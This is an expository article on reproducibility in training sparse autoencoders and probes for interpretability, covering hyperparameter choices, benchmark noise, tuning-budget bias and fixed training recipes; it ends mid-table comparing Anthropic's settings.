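# Fully automated training of probes and sparse autoencoders as a reproducibility standard

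## What is automated, and three meanings of reproducibility

Probes and sparse autoencoders are small models that interpretability researchers train on the internal activity of a large neural network to find out what the network represents. Training either one involves many choices, such as which text to use, how long to train and how heavily to penalise complexity. People usually make these choices by judgement and a few trial runs, so two competent people can end up with different tools. One possible remedy is a fixed procedure, written as code, that runs from the network's activity to the finished tool without anyone adjusting it along the way. Whether this makes results reproducible depends on what "reproducible" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

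### Activations and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, one of the small models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Each activation in that model can be seen as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most work on probes and sparse autoencoders assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the point lies along that direction.

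A probe looks for one such direction. The researcher collects activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and gives each a label $y_i$, say 1 if the sentence is in French and 0 if it is not. Training then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, which turn an activation into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_i + b)}}$$

The fit minimises the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

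If $w \cdot a_i + b$ is 2, the probability is about 0.88. The example then adds 0.13 to the sum if its true label is 1 and 2.13 if its true label is 0, so confident mistakes add the most. People usually also add a penalty on large weights. Even with a tool this simple, a researcher still has to choose the layer, the token position, the labelled examples, the strength of the penalty and the probability above which a sentence counts as French.

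### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, so no one has to name a property first. SAEs are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If only a few concepts are present at a time, it should be possible to find a large set of directions such that any given activation can be rebuilt by adding a few of them together.

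In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations whose true directions are known, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $a$ into a longer list $f$. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. These columns together are the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero; in the classic version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results to give $\hat{a}$, the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

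$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ is a penalty that grows as more latents become active. The sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The usual measure of the outcome is L0, the average number of latents active per input. Many SAEs carry an extra term to prevent dead latents, which never or almost never become active and so waste room in the dictionary.

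The value of $\lambda$ can determine which latents represent an activation, and the activation alone does not determine which value to use. Suppose the activation is $a = (3.1,\ 3.9)$ and the dictionary has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions, with offsets of $-4$, $-4$ and $0$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. The latents are $-0.9$, $-0.1$ and $4.98$ before the ReLU, so $f = (0,\ 0,\ 4.98)$ after it. With one latent active, the decoder returns $4.98 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.988,\ 3.984)$, a squared error of 0.0196. If the offsets are instead $0$, $0$ and $-5$, the code becomes $(3.1,\ 3.9,\ 0)$, with two active latents and zero error. If $S$ is the sum of the latents, it equals 4.98 for the first code and 7 for the second, so the first has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.0097 and the second when it is below.

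Some latents in a real SAE are readable. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds almost only to apostrophes, and removing it from the model's activations mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s".

The main types of SAE differ in how they keep latents switched off:

| Type | How it enforces sparsity | Sparsity settings still to choose |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalises the sum of the latents, which also shrinks the active ones | $\lambda$ |
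| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes anything below it | $\lambda$, a starting threshold, a bandwidth used in learning the thresholds |
| TopK | Keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input | $k$ |
| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of $k$ per input across a training batch, so some inputs get more than others | $k$ |
| Matryoshka | Makes nested parts of the dictionary each rebuild the activation alone, usually on top of BatchTopK | $k$, the sizes of the nested parts |

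Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used open-source library SAELens, classifies L1 and TopK as legacy designs and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. The right-hand column matters more here. TopK removes $\lambda$ from the search, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but the values of $k$ they list from published work range from 32 to 150. Someone still has to decide how sparse the SAE should be, although $k$ is easier to interpret than $\lambda$.

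Besides sparsity, the sample run in the SAELens guide fixes the model, the layer and the dataset. It also uses 16,384 latents, a learning rate of 0.00005, 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, two warm-up schedules and a random seed of 42. Each of these numbers is defensible, but many other values would be too.

### Defensible choices and forking paths

Such choices do change what probes and SAEs show, but the general case for worrying about them came from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data "researcher degrees of freedom". These include when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop and which variables to control for. They pointed out that each option can be reasonable. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found researchers discarding responses as "too fast"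 if they were in the fastest 2.5%, or under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. A researcher can therefore pick whichever reasonable rule best supports the hypothesis.

To show how far this can go, they had 20 undergraduates listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. Using real data and legitimate statistics, and controlling for the age of each student's father, they obtained a statistically significant result that the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger. They then simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise, for which a test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures raised that rate to 9.5%, and combining four common kinds of flexibility raised it to 60.7%. As a remedy, they mostly proposed disclosure, but they also wanted researchers to decide before collecting data when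 they would stop, and to report that rule in the paper. They cared less about which rule researchers chose.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem extends beyond researchers who try analyses until one works. Write $T(y;\varphi)$ for a test on data $y$ with analysis choices $\varphi$. A researcher who preregisters fixes $\varphi$ before seeing $y$, while one who fishes for significance runs many versions and reports the best. They thought most researchers do neither. Most run a single analysis, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, but would have run a different one if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken compared two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One team counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. The other counted days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25, and left out the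 rest. Both teams found significant results, possibly without feeling that they had made a choice.

Gelman and Loken state that the problem remains even when the analysis is a deterministic function of the data, because a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data. An adaptive rule, which measures something during training and changes a setting in response, is such a function. Writing $\varphi$ as code lets others inspect the forks but does not remove them. Anyone can run the code on shuffled labels or random activations and count how often it reports a finding, which nobody can do with a researcher's judgement. That seems a real gain, though a narrower one than the word "objective" suggests.

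The analogy with psychology is loose in one respect, since few papers on probes or SAEs depend on a p-value. Researchers are usually tempted instead by a better reconstruction score than a rival's, or a probe accuracy high enough to report. The problem otherwise has the same structure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which discusses it for a neighbouring kind of experiment, notes that many of the choices there are easy to vary, affect the result and "lack principled defaults", and that they multiply with one another. All of this is also true of the SAELens configuration above.

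Gelman and Loken were lukewarm about fixing everything beforehand. They wrote that in most of their own projects, they had learned too much from looking at the data to give that up. Where new data are easy to collect, they preferred to explore freely and then repeat the study under a protocol fixed in advance. New activations are very easy to collect, so a team could experiment freely on one model, then freeze the code and run it once on a model the team had never used.

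### What "hands-off" has to mean

That suggests a definition. A hands-off pipeline is a function

$$\text{tool} = P(A,\ D,\ C,\ B,\ s)$$

where $A$ is the activations, $D$ the data behind them (the text and, for a probe, the labels), $C$ the code with every constant in it, $B$ the tuning budget and $s$ the random seed. The tool is a probe or an SAE ready for use. The function has no argument for what a person thought of the last run. Between the start and the finished tool, nobody makes or changes a decision.

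Whether training counts as automated depends on where the procedure starts. Nearly all SAE training runs unattended once launched, but a person tunes the settings between runs. For example, if L0 has not fallen by the end of a run with the original JumpReLU penalty, the SAELens guide advises raising the bandwidth and perhaps the starting threshold, and presumably running again. The procedure therefore has to start when anyone first trains on the activations in question, and it has to include every trial run. If the pipeline needs to search for good settings, that search is part of $P$ and counts toward $B$.

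A practical test of automation is to give the code to a stranger with a new model. If the stranger has to look at a training curve and change a number, the pipeline was unattended but not automated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly automated the training of their L1 and JumpReLU SAEs by writing a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches a target. Nobody has to pick $\lambda$, but someone still picks the target, and someone wrote the controller and chose its constants. Those constants are now inside $C$, where a reader is less likely to look for them. The definition allows these choices because it restricts only when people make them.

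### Three things people call reproducibility

Researchers use "reproducibility" inconsistently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers on the subject into eight categories. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves the term for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) adopts a much stricter definition, under which independent investigators working from the original documentation must draw the same conclusions. Three meanings are relevant to probes and SAEs, and the case for automation differs under each.

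Repeatability, the simplest of the three meanings, is getting the same tool from the same run. With identical activations, data, code, budget and seed, a second team should end up with identical weights, or nearly so, since different hardware can round the same arithmetic differently. A hand-tuned SAE is just as repeatable as an automated one if its maker saves the settings, and the SAELens guide points readers to published SAEs that come with a file listing theirs. But that file omits the earlier, abandoned runs and the reasons for abandoning them. An automated pipeline makes the search repeatable as well as the final run, provided that the budget counts configurations or training steps. With a budget in hours, a faster machine could try more settings and reach a different tool. Repeatability does not guarantee correctness, and the National Academies give the example of a coding error, which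 an exact rerun will reproduce.

Fair comparison means testing two methods on equal terms. Raff and colleagues call this model selection, and it was the largest of their eight categories, with about a fifth of the papers. Researchers often tune their own method carefully and run the rival's on default settings. Raff and colleagues report a related problem in metric learning, where papers credited gains to a new technique after also changing layers and optimisers relative to the older baselines. The case for automation looks strongest here, because if the same code tunes both methods with the same budget, the inventor can't favour their own method during the run. The controller in *SynthSAEBench* let Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this kind of comparison. They trained L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at chosen L0 values between 15 and 45, with five seeds for each value, and compared them with types that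 fix L0 by design. Without the controller, a difference between two architectures could simply be a difference in sparsity.

Equal terms for comparing methods are hard to define, as researchers in automated model search (AutoML) found in their own dispute over reproducibility. Barez and colleagues recommend TopK when compute is limited, and report that JumpReLU achieved the best reconstruction at matched sparsity but needed extensive tuning. Under identical rules, then, TopK might well win with a small budget and JumpReLU with a large one. A fair comparison would have to report the winner as a function of the budget $B$.

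Robustness, the most demanding meaning, requires a scientific conclusion to hold under other reasonable choices. The clearest measurement comes from circuit discovery, a neighbouring method for finding the subset of a model's connections responsible for some behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) preregistered a grid of seven analytic choices, with every option taken from a published implementation, and applied it to GPT-2 small on one task, completing sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim about how the model does this. Two of these picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, with 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, while the second most common, with 28.5%, placed it in the late ones. Fixing the most influential choice,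 the evaluation metric, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. These figures should not be generalised, because they come from one small model and one task, and circuits are neither probes nor SAEs, but the same reasoning applies. If a standard had prescribed any one of the combinations that produced a claim, every analyst would have reported the same claim without learning that at least 58.9% of the alternatives contradict or alter it.

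Under this meaning, a single compulsory pipeline could do harm, because it produces agreement by leaving no room for disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends, again for circuits, that researchers test how their results respond to different settings and rerun the analysis on at least 100 resamples of the data, with an average overlap above 0.8 as a tentative threshold for calling a circuit stable. Tuning a hundred runs by hand is impractical, but a fully automated pipeline can do them all and vary the settings too. This helps only if the standard requires researchers to report the spread of results and not just one approved answer.

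No standards body, regulator, conference or laboratory appears to require that probes or SAEs come from a fully automated pipeline, under any of the three meanings of reproducibility. The closest equivalents are recommendations, such as that of Barez and colleagues, who ask researchers to report the share of dead latents, the rate of duplicates and the stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction error. This recommendation covers reporting and leaves the training to the researcher. The passages of the EU's AI Act that Mahale quotes require providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, but do not mention how to train interpretability tools. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no standardised way to audit its experiments. They propose a public platform where guidelines could develop from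 replications and criticism, but deliberately do not write the guidelines themselves because they think good practice is still unclear.

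## The training choices and how much they change results

Anyone who trains an SAE with SAELens first fills in a long configuration. Some settings determine the SAE's training data: the model, the layer, the place within the layer, the text and the length of each passage. Others set the width of the dictionary and either $\lambda$ or $k$. The learning rate scales each adjustment to the weights, and people often increase it from zero over the first steps (warm-up) and reduce it towards zero at the end (decay). The remaining settings cover the batch size, the total number of tokens, a way of preventing dead latents, a random seed, and how many checkpoints (saved copies) to keep during training.

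Even routine settings can affect results. Decode Research reports that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, and that its developers aren't sure why. It also warns that its library's default settings may not be best for real SAEs, and suggests starting with the values from a published SAE. This is sensible advice for a beginner, but it means several papers can use the same learning rate without anyone having compared it with the alternatives.

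### How three papers filled in the list

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, now the standard suite of SAE evaluations, and trained over 200 SAEs to go with it. Chanin (2026) later tested how reliable the suite's scores are in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) proposed a new type of SAE meant to have fewer dead latents in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. All three papers trained SAEs on the Pile, a large public collection of text, but most of their other training choices differed. The table gives Chaudhry and colleagues' settings for the smaller of their two language models.

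| Choice | Karvonen and colleagues | Chanin | Chaudhry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Pythia-70M, layer 3 |
| Passage length | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Width | about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Schedule | warm-up for 1,000 steps, decay over the last 20% | no warm-up, decay over the last 20% | constant |
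| Batch size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Tokens | 500 million | 300 million or 1.5 billion | 205 million |
| Dead latents | decoder starts as the encoder's transpose | auxiliary loss | no auxiliary loss for any type |

To prepare the activations, Karvonen and colleagues divided them all by a single constant, while Chaudhry and colleagues rescaled each one to the same length, which discards any information in its original length.

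Nobody seems to have surveyed which of these settings SAE papers usually report. All three papers give the model, layer, text, width, learning rate, batch size and number of tokens, which suggests a norm, but three papers are weak evidence. It is less clear whether papers usually report seeds, since the list of training settings in *SAEBench* does not include them. The search that led to the final settings is even harder to recover. Chanin estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much compute as the reported experiments. Chanin left out runs that did not change the qualitative findings, including sweeps over batch size and other schedules for L0.

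### Changing one choice at a time

*SAEBench* is the best evidence on how much these choices change the results. Karvonen and colleagues varied the type of SAE (seven types), the width and the L0 (six targets from 20 to 640), and fed every SAE identical text in an identical order. In announcing the suite, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues described this as "holding all else constant". They scored the SAEs on eight metrics:

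- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.
- For automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which passages activate that latent.
- Sparse probing picks the few latents most related to a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, and trains a probe on those alone.
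- Absorption counts cases where a latent for a general concept, such as "starts with S", stays silent because a more specific latent covers that word instead.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing certain latents removes the model's knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact.
- RAVEL tests whether an edit can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its inhabitants still speak French.
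- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class damages only that class's probe.

No configuration was best on every metric. A lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret. A higher L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption, while sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Increasing the width from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and interpretability, but it worsened absorption for every SAE type (only slightly for Matryoshka) and SCR for most.

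The type of SAE also had a large effect, and the ranking depended on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, but they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK. A team that judged its SAEs by reconstruction alone, as much of the earlier work did, would have rejected them. Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, perhaps because a model that small represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. Training time had less effect than one might expect, as many metrics got most of the way to their final level within the first 50 million of the 500 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues caution, however, that small numerical gains may hide larger qualitative ones.

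However, using the same settings for every SAE does not guarantee equal treatment. Decode Research recommends at least 2 billion training tokens for JumpReLU SAEs with the original penalty, but Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million. They also trained wide and narrow SAEs for the same number of steps, so the wide ones used more computation, as they point out. Both decisions are reasonable, but other equally reasonable choices might have changed some of the rankings.

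### Noise in the scores

Some of the differences between SAEs may be due to chance. In an appendix to *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plot the SCR, TPP and sparse probing scores of the 16,000-latent SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. They see clear trends in some metrics but too much random variation for fine comparisons between SAE types. Averaging out that variation would take many seeds, which they consider often too expensive on real language models. They judge the variation from the plots and don't estimate its size.

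Chanin, who had also worked on *SAEBench*, later supplied one. The method was to take a single published SAE and run each evaluation on it five times, changing only the seed of the evaluation. Since the SAE stayed the same, any spread in the scores had to come from the metric. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, then two SAEs with one score each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

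for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor $t_{0.025,\,4}$, about 2.78, allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

For sparse probing with a single latent, $s$ was 0.009, so two SAEs need to differ by 0.035 in accuracy to be told apart. SCR with ten latents deleted requires a difference of 0.031, and the average score was 0.174. TPP with 50 latents deleted requires a difference of 0.083, and the average score was 0.094, so a single run can barely distinguish a typical SAE from a useless one. The most dependable probing metric was a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and requires a difference of 0.004 to 0.008.

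Those figures leave out the noise from training. To include it, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. On nine of the 34 scores, each seed produced a different winner among the four. Only seven scores, four of them measures of reconstruction, showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would explain. Three seeds on one language model can't give precise figures, but the suite seems to be a poor guide to small changes in settings, which make up most tuning. It did better on a second set of very different SAEs, which varied in type and $k$. Rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 on that set, compared with 0.08 on the four similar SAEs.

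Computing the metrics also involves choices. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues tried the mean and the maximum of each latent over a passage and kept the mean, which gave slightly higher accuracy. For RAVEL, they left out the SAE's reconstruction error because including it often lowered the combined score by about 0.02, which is five times the difference Chanin requires between two SAEs on the same score. The same rule applied to every SAE, so it did not obviously favour any of them, but scores from a lab that chose differently would not be comparable.

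### When one method gets more attempts

Tuning introduces a further problem if the methods under comparison do not get the same amount of it. Chaudhry and colleagues are unusually open about this, because they list every value they tried on Pythia-70M:

| Type | What they varied | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | $k$ (6 values) | 6 |
| L1 | $\lambda$ (5) | 5 |
| Elastic net | $\lambda$ (3), weight of a second, squared penalty (4) | 12 |
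| Adaptive LASSO | $\lambda$ (3), three settings of a rule that penalises rarely active latents more (2, 2 and 3) | 36 |
| Adaptive elastic net, their own method | all five of these settings | up to 144 |

The last three counts assume that they ran every combination, as their phrase "combinatorial sweep" suggests. If so, their own method had up to 24 times as many configurations as TopK, its main rival.

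They plotted all the configurations, over three seeds, to show how reconstruction and dead latents varied with L0. Their tables compared their method with TopK at an L0 of about 16, 32 and 128, but they did not say how they chose among the configurations that landed near each target. A full sweep on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B would have taken too much compute, so they kept the Pythia settings and adjusted only $\lambda$ to reach the desired L0.

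Even with the extra attempts, the new method did not clearly beat TopK. At an L0 of about 32, TopK explained 76.0% of the variance in the activations and the new method explained 71.9%, but 13.9% of TopK's latents were dead, compared with 1.3% of the new method's. At an L0 of about 16, TopK did better on both measures. The gap in dead latents at 32 is probably too large to be explained by a lucky pick, since the ranges over three seeds are far apart. Trying many settings also did not help adaptive LASSO, because a large share of its runs collapsed.

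Chaudhry and colleagues ran TopK without the auxiliary loss that people normally add to revive dead latents, and this choice seems more likely to have shaped the result. They wanted to equalise compute and to test whether their method could work without such aids. The comparison is fair for that test, but it is much weaker evidence of how the new method compares with TopK as people use it in practice.

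Automating one setting does not prevent this kind of asymmetry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a controller to match L0 across SAE types, but they also adjusted the starting threshold and bandwidth of their JumpReLU SAEs by hand to suit the artificial data. They designed a new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs, which then scored best on latent quality. They disclose both changes and also report Matryoshka's results under the old loss, so readers can at least see how much the new loss contributed.

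### The best of many runs

Extra attempts raise a method's best score even if the method is no better than its rival. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each run's score is the same true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a researcher runs a method $n$ times and reports the best score, that score will exceed the true value on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

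where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. For 6 runs the excess is about $1.27\sigma$ and for 36 runs about $2.12\sigma$, so the method with 36 runs gets a false advantage of about $0.85\sigma$. The chance that it wins is easier to work out. All 42 runs are equally likely to be the highest, and 36 of them belong to one method, which therefore wins 36 times out of 42, or 86% of the time. With 144 runs against 6, the false advantage is about $1.4\sigma$ and the chance of winning 96%.

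If $\sigma$ were 0.009, the noise Chanin measured for sparse probing with one latent, the advantage from 36 runs would be less than 0.008 in accuracy. Applying Chanin's threshold of 0.035 would nearly always rule out a false win of that size, but printing the higher number in bold would not.

Real sweeps do not satisfy these assumptions. Their configurations differ in true quality and in sparsity, and the six TopK runs have different L0 values by design. Only one has an L0 of 32, whereas several versions of the adaptive elastic net may have an L0 close to that. The calculation therefore shows how the bias can arise but does not estimate its size in the paper by Chaudhry and colleagues, where it could be larger or smaller. In the idealised case, rerunning each method's winning configuration with fresh seeds removes the bias, because the luck does not carry over. Another remedy is to give each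 method the same tuning budget.

### What a pipeline could take over

An automated pipeline could make many of these choices. A fixed recipe or an automatic search can set the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size, the number of tokens and the protection against dead latents, and a controller can adjust $\lambda$ to reach a given target L0. The code can also save checkpoints by rule and repeat the run with several seeds, which prevents researchers from picking the checkpoint or seed that makes the results look best. The target L0 and the width are harder to automate, because the best values depend on what the SAE is for, and a badly chosen L0 can make the latents wrong.

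Someone has to choose the layer, the data and the metric before the pipeline can train and compare runs. The layer and data are inputs, and the metric is part of the code. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine their eight metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Anyone who automates the search has to choose those weights or rely on a single metric, and a bad choice would distort the results without any further human involvement. For example, TPP with 500 latents deleted fell during training in all four SAEs that Chanin followed for 1.5 billion tokens, so a pipeline that kept the checkpoint with the highest TPP would tend to discard most of the training.

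## Fixed recipes: default values, scaling rules and built-in constraints

A fixed recipe is the easiest way to take choices away from whoever runs the training. It puts every setting into the code $C$ and reduces the tuning budget $B$ to a single run. Some recipes build a constraint into the SAE, some compute a setting from a formula, and others list default values. Someone made each choice earlier, usually while working on a different model, so it may not suit the new one.

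### Setting L0 directly

The sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ is an obvious candidate for removal, because it controls L0 only indirectly. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) had to find values of $\lambda$ that gave their JumpReLU SAEs an L0 of about 16, 32 and 64. These were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma needed a $\lambda$ five times larger at an L0 of 16 but only 1.25 times larger at 64, so no single factor would have converted one model's settings to the other's.

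TopK avoids the problem by dropping the penalty, which leaves only the reconstruction error to minimise. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied this older idea to large language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. For their L1 baseline on GPT-2 small, they swept four learning rates and five values of $\lambda$, and tried two schedules for reviving dead latents. Because $\lambda$ doesn't set L0 exactly, they had to interpolate between runs to compare types of autoencoder at equal sparsity. With TopK they could set L0 directly, and it also reconstructed activations better than L1 at the same sparsity.

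BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so it keeps an average of $k$ latents per input. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch holds two inputs, whose latents are $(5, 4, 3)$ and $(2, 1, 0.5)$ before selection. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAEs had a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

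This creates a difficulty after training, because the latents for one sentence should not depend on which other sentences happen to share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest surviving value over a number of batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on input $i$ in batch $X$. The smallest value kept in the example is 2. The finished SAE keeps every latent whose value is above $\theta$, however many there are, so its L0 on new text only approximates $k$ and could drift if the text differs from the training data.

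The remaining setting is $k$, which defaults to 100 in SAELens, according to Decode Research. Bussmann and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64. Determining whether any of these values is correct for a given layer is a separate problem.

### The constants that come with TopK

Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die. They used two remedies. They start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and they add an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to do. If $e = a - \hat{a}$ is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, the auxiliary loss asks the dead latents to rebuild it:

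$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of $e$ from only the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest values. With both remedies, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

For the auxiliary loss, Gao and colleagues typically set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512, and count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. They report that training is not very sensitive to $\alpha$ or $k_{\text{aux}}$. They choose $k_{\text{aux}}$ as a power of two near half the length of the model's activations, which gives 512 for GPT-2 small. OpenAI used the same $k_{\text{aux}}$ and the same 10-million-token threshold when it later trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). GPT-4o is almost certainly much wider than GPT-2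 small, so OpenAI seems to have reused the value without applying the rule.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead uses a window of about 1 million tokens and an $\alpha$ of 1/30. *SPARC* (2025) counts a latent as dead if it is active on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs for more than 1,000 consecutive training steps, and its code then resets the latent. That threshold makes sense for SPARC's 8,192 latents with $k = 64$, where the average latent is active about 8 times in 1,000. The same rule would count the average latent in the GPT-4o SAE as dead, because it is active only about 3 times in 100,000.

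The window also affects how many latents are reported as dead. A latent that activates at random, on average once in 2 million tokens, has a 61% chance of staying silent for 1 million tokens ($e^{-0.5}$) but only a 0.7% chance for 10 million ($e^{-5}$). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that dead latents increased in their BatchTopK SAEs, and especially their Matryoshka SAEs, at an L0 of 15, despite the auxiliary loss. These latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive under the window used. Two papers that both report "1% dead latents" may therefore not be comparable if their windows differ.

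### Learning rates from small runs

A formula, unlike a constant, can adapt a setting to the size of the SAE. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with $n$ = 2,048 to 65,536 latents at different learning rates and found that the largest rate at which training converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They chose learning rates for large SAEs by extrapolating the trend in the best rates for small ones. Their widest SAE had 16 million latents, about 250 times as many as the widest in that experiment.

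EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a similar formula into its SAE library. As EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* explains, the default learning rate follows an inverse square root law in the number of latents. If $\eta_0$ is the right rate for $n_0$ latents, the rate for $n$ latents is

$$\eta(n) = \eta_0\sqrt{\frac{n_0}{n}}$$

so an SAE with four times as many latents trains at half the rate. The user does not have to choose $n$ directly either, because the library multiplies the length of the activation by an expansion factor. With a factor of 32, Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 numbers, gets 24,576 latents. Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 numbers, gets 131,072. The ratio is about 5.3, so the rate for Llama is $1/\sqrt{5.3}$, or 0.43, times the rate for Pythia.

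The formula leaves out several things that could matter, such as the layer, the text and the length of training. Length matters a good deal. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for training until the error stops falling was about four times smaller than the best rate for a fixed amount of compute. Under the square root law, it would take a 16-fold increase in width to lower the rate that much, so a team that enters the right width could still get a rate about four times too high or too low if the formula was fitted for the other training goal.

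It's also unclear how well such rules transfer between layers. Gao and colleagues fitted another law, which predicts reconstruction error from $n$ and $k$, but *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that they fitted it at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through a GPT-4-series model. They did not test whether the law changes from layer to layer. The learning-rate rule may still hold at other layers, but anyone who applies it to every layer is assuming that it does.

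EleutherAI's library has no L1 option, because its developers believe TopK is better in every respect, and it does not let users set a different rate for each layer. These limits make runs by different teams more alike, but without an L1 option, nobody can use the library to check whether TopK is better.

### Anthropic's recipes

Anthropic has published complete lists of settings. The table compares those in the April 2024 and January 2025 editions of its *Circuits Updates*.

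| Setting | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | ReLU with an L1 penalty | JumpReLU with a tanh penalty |
| Default $\lambda$ | 5 | 20 |
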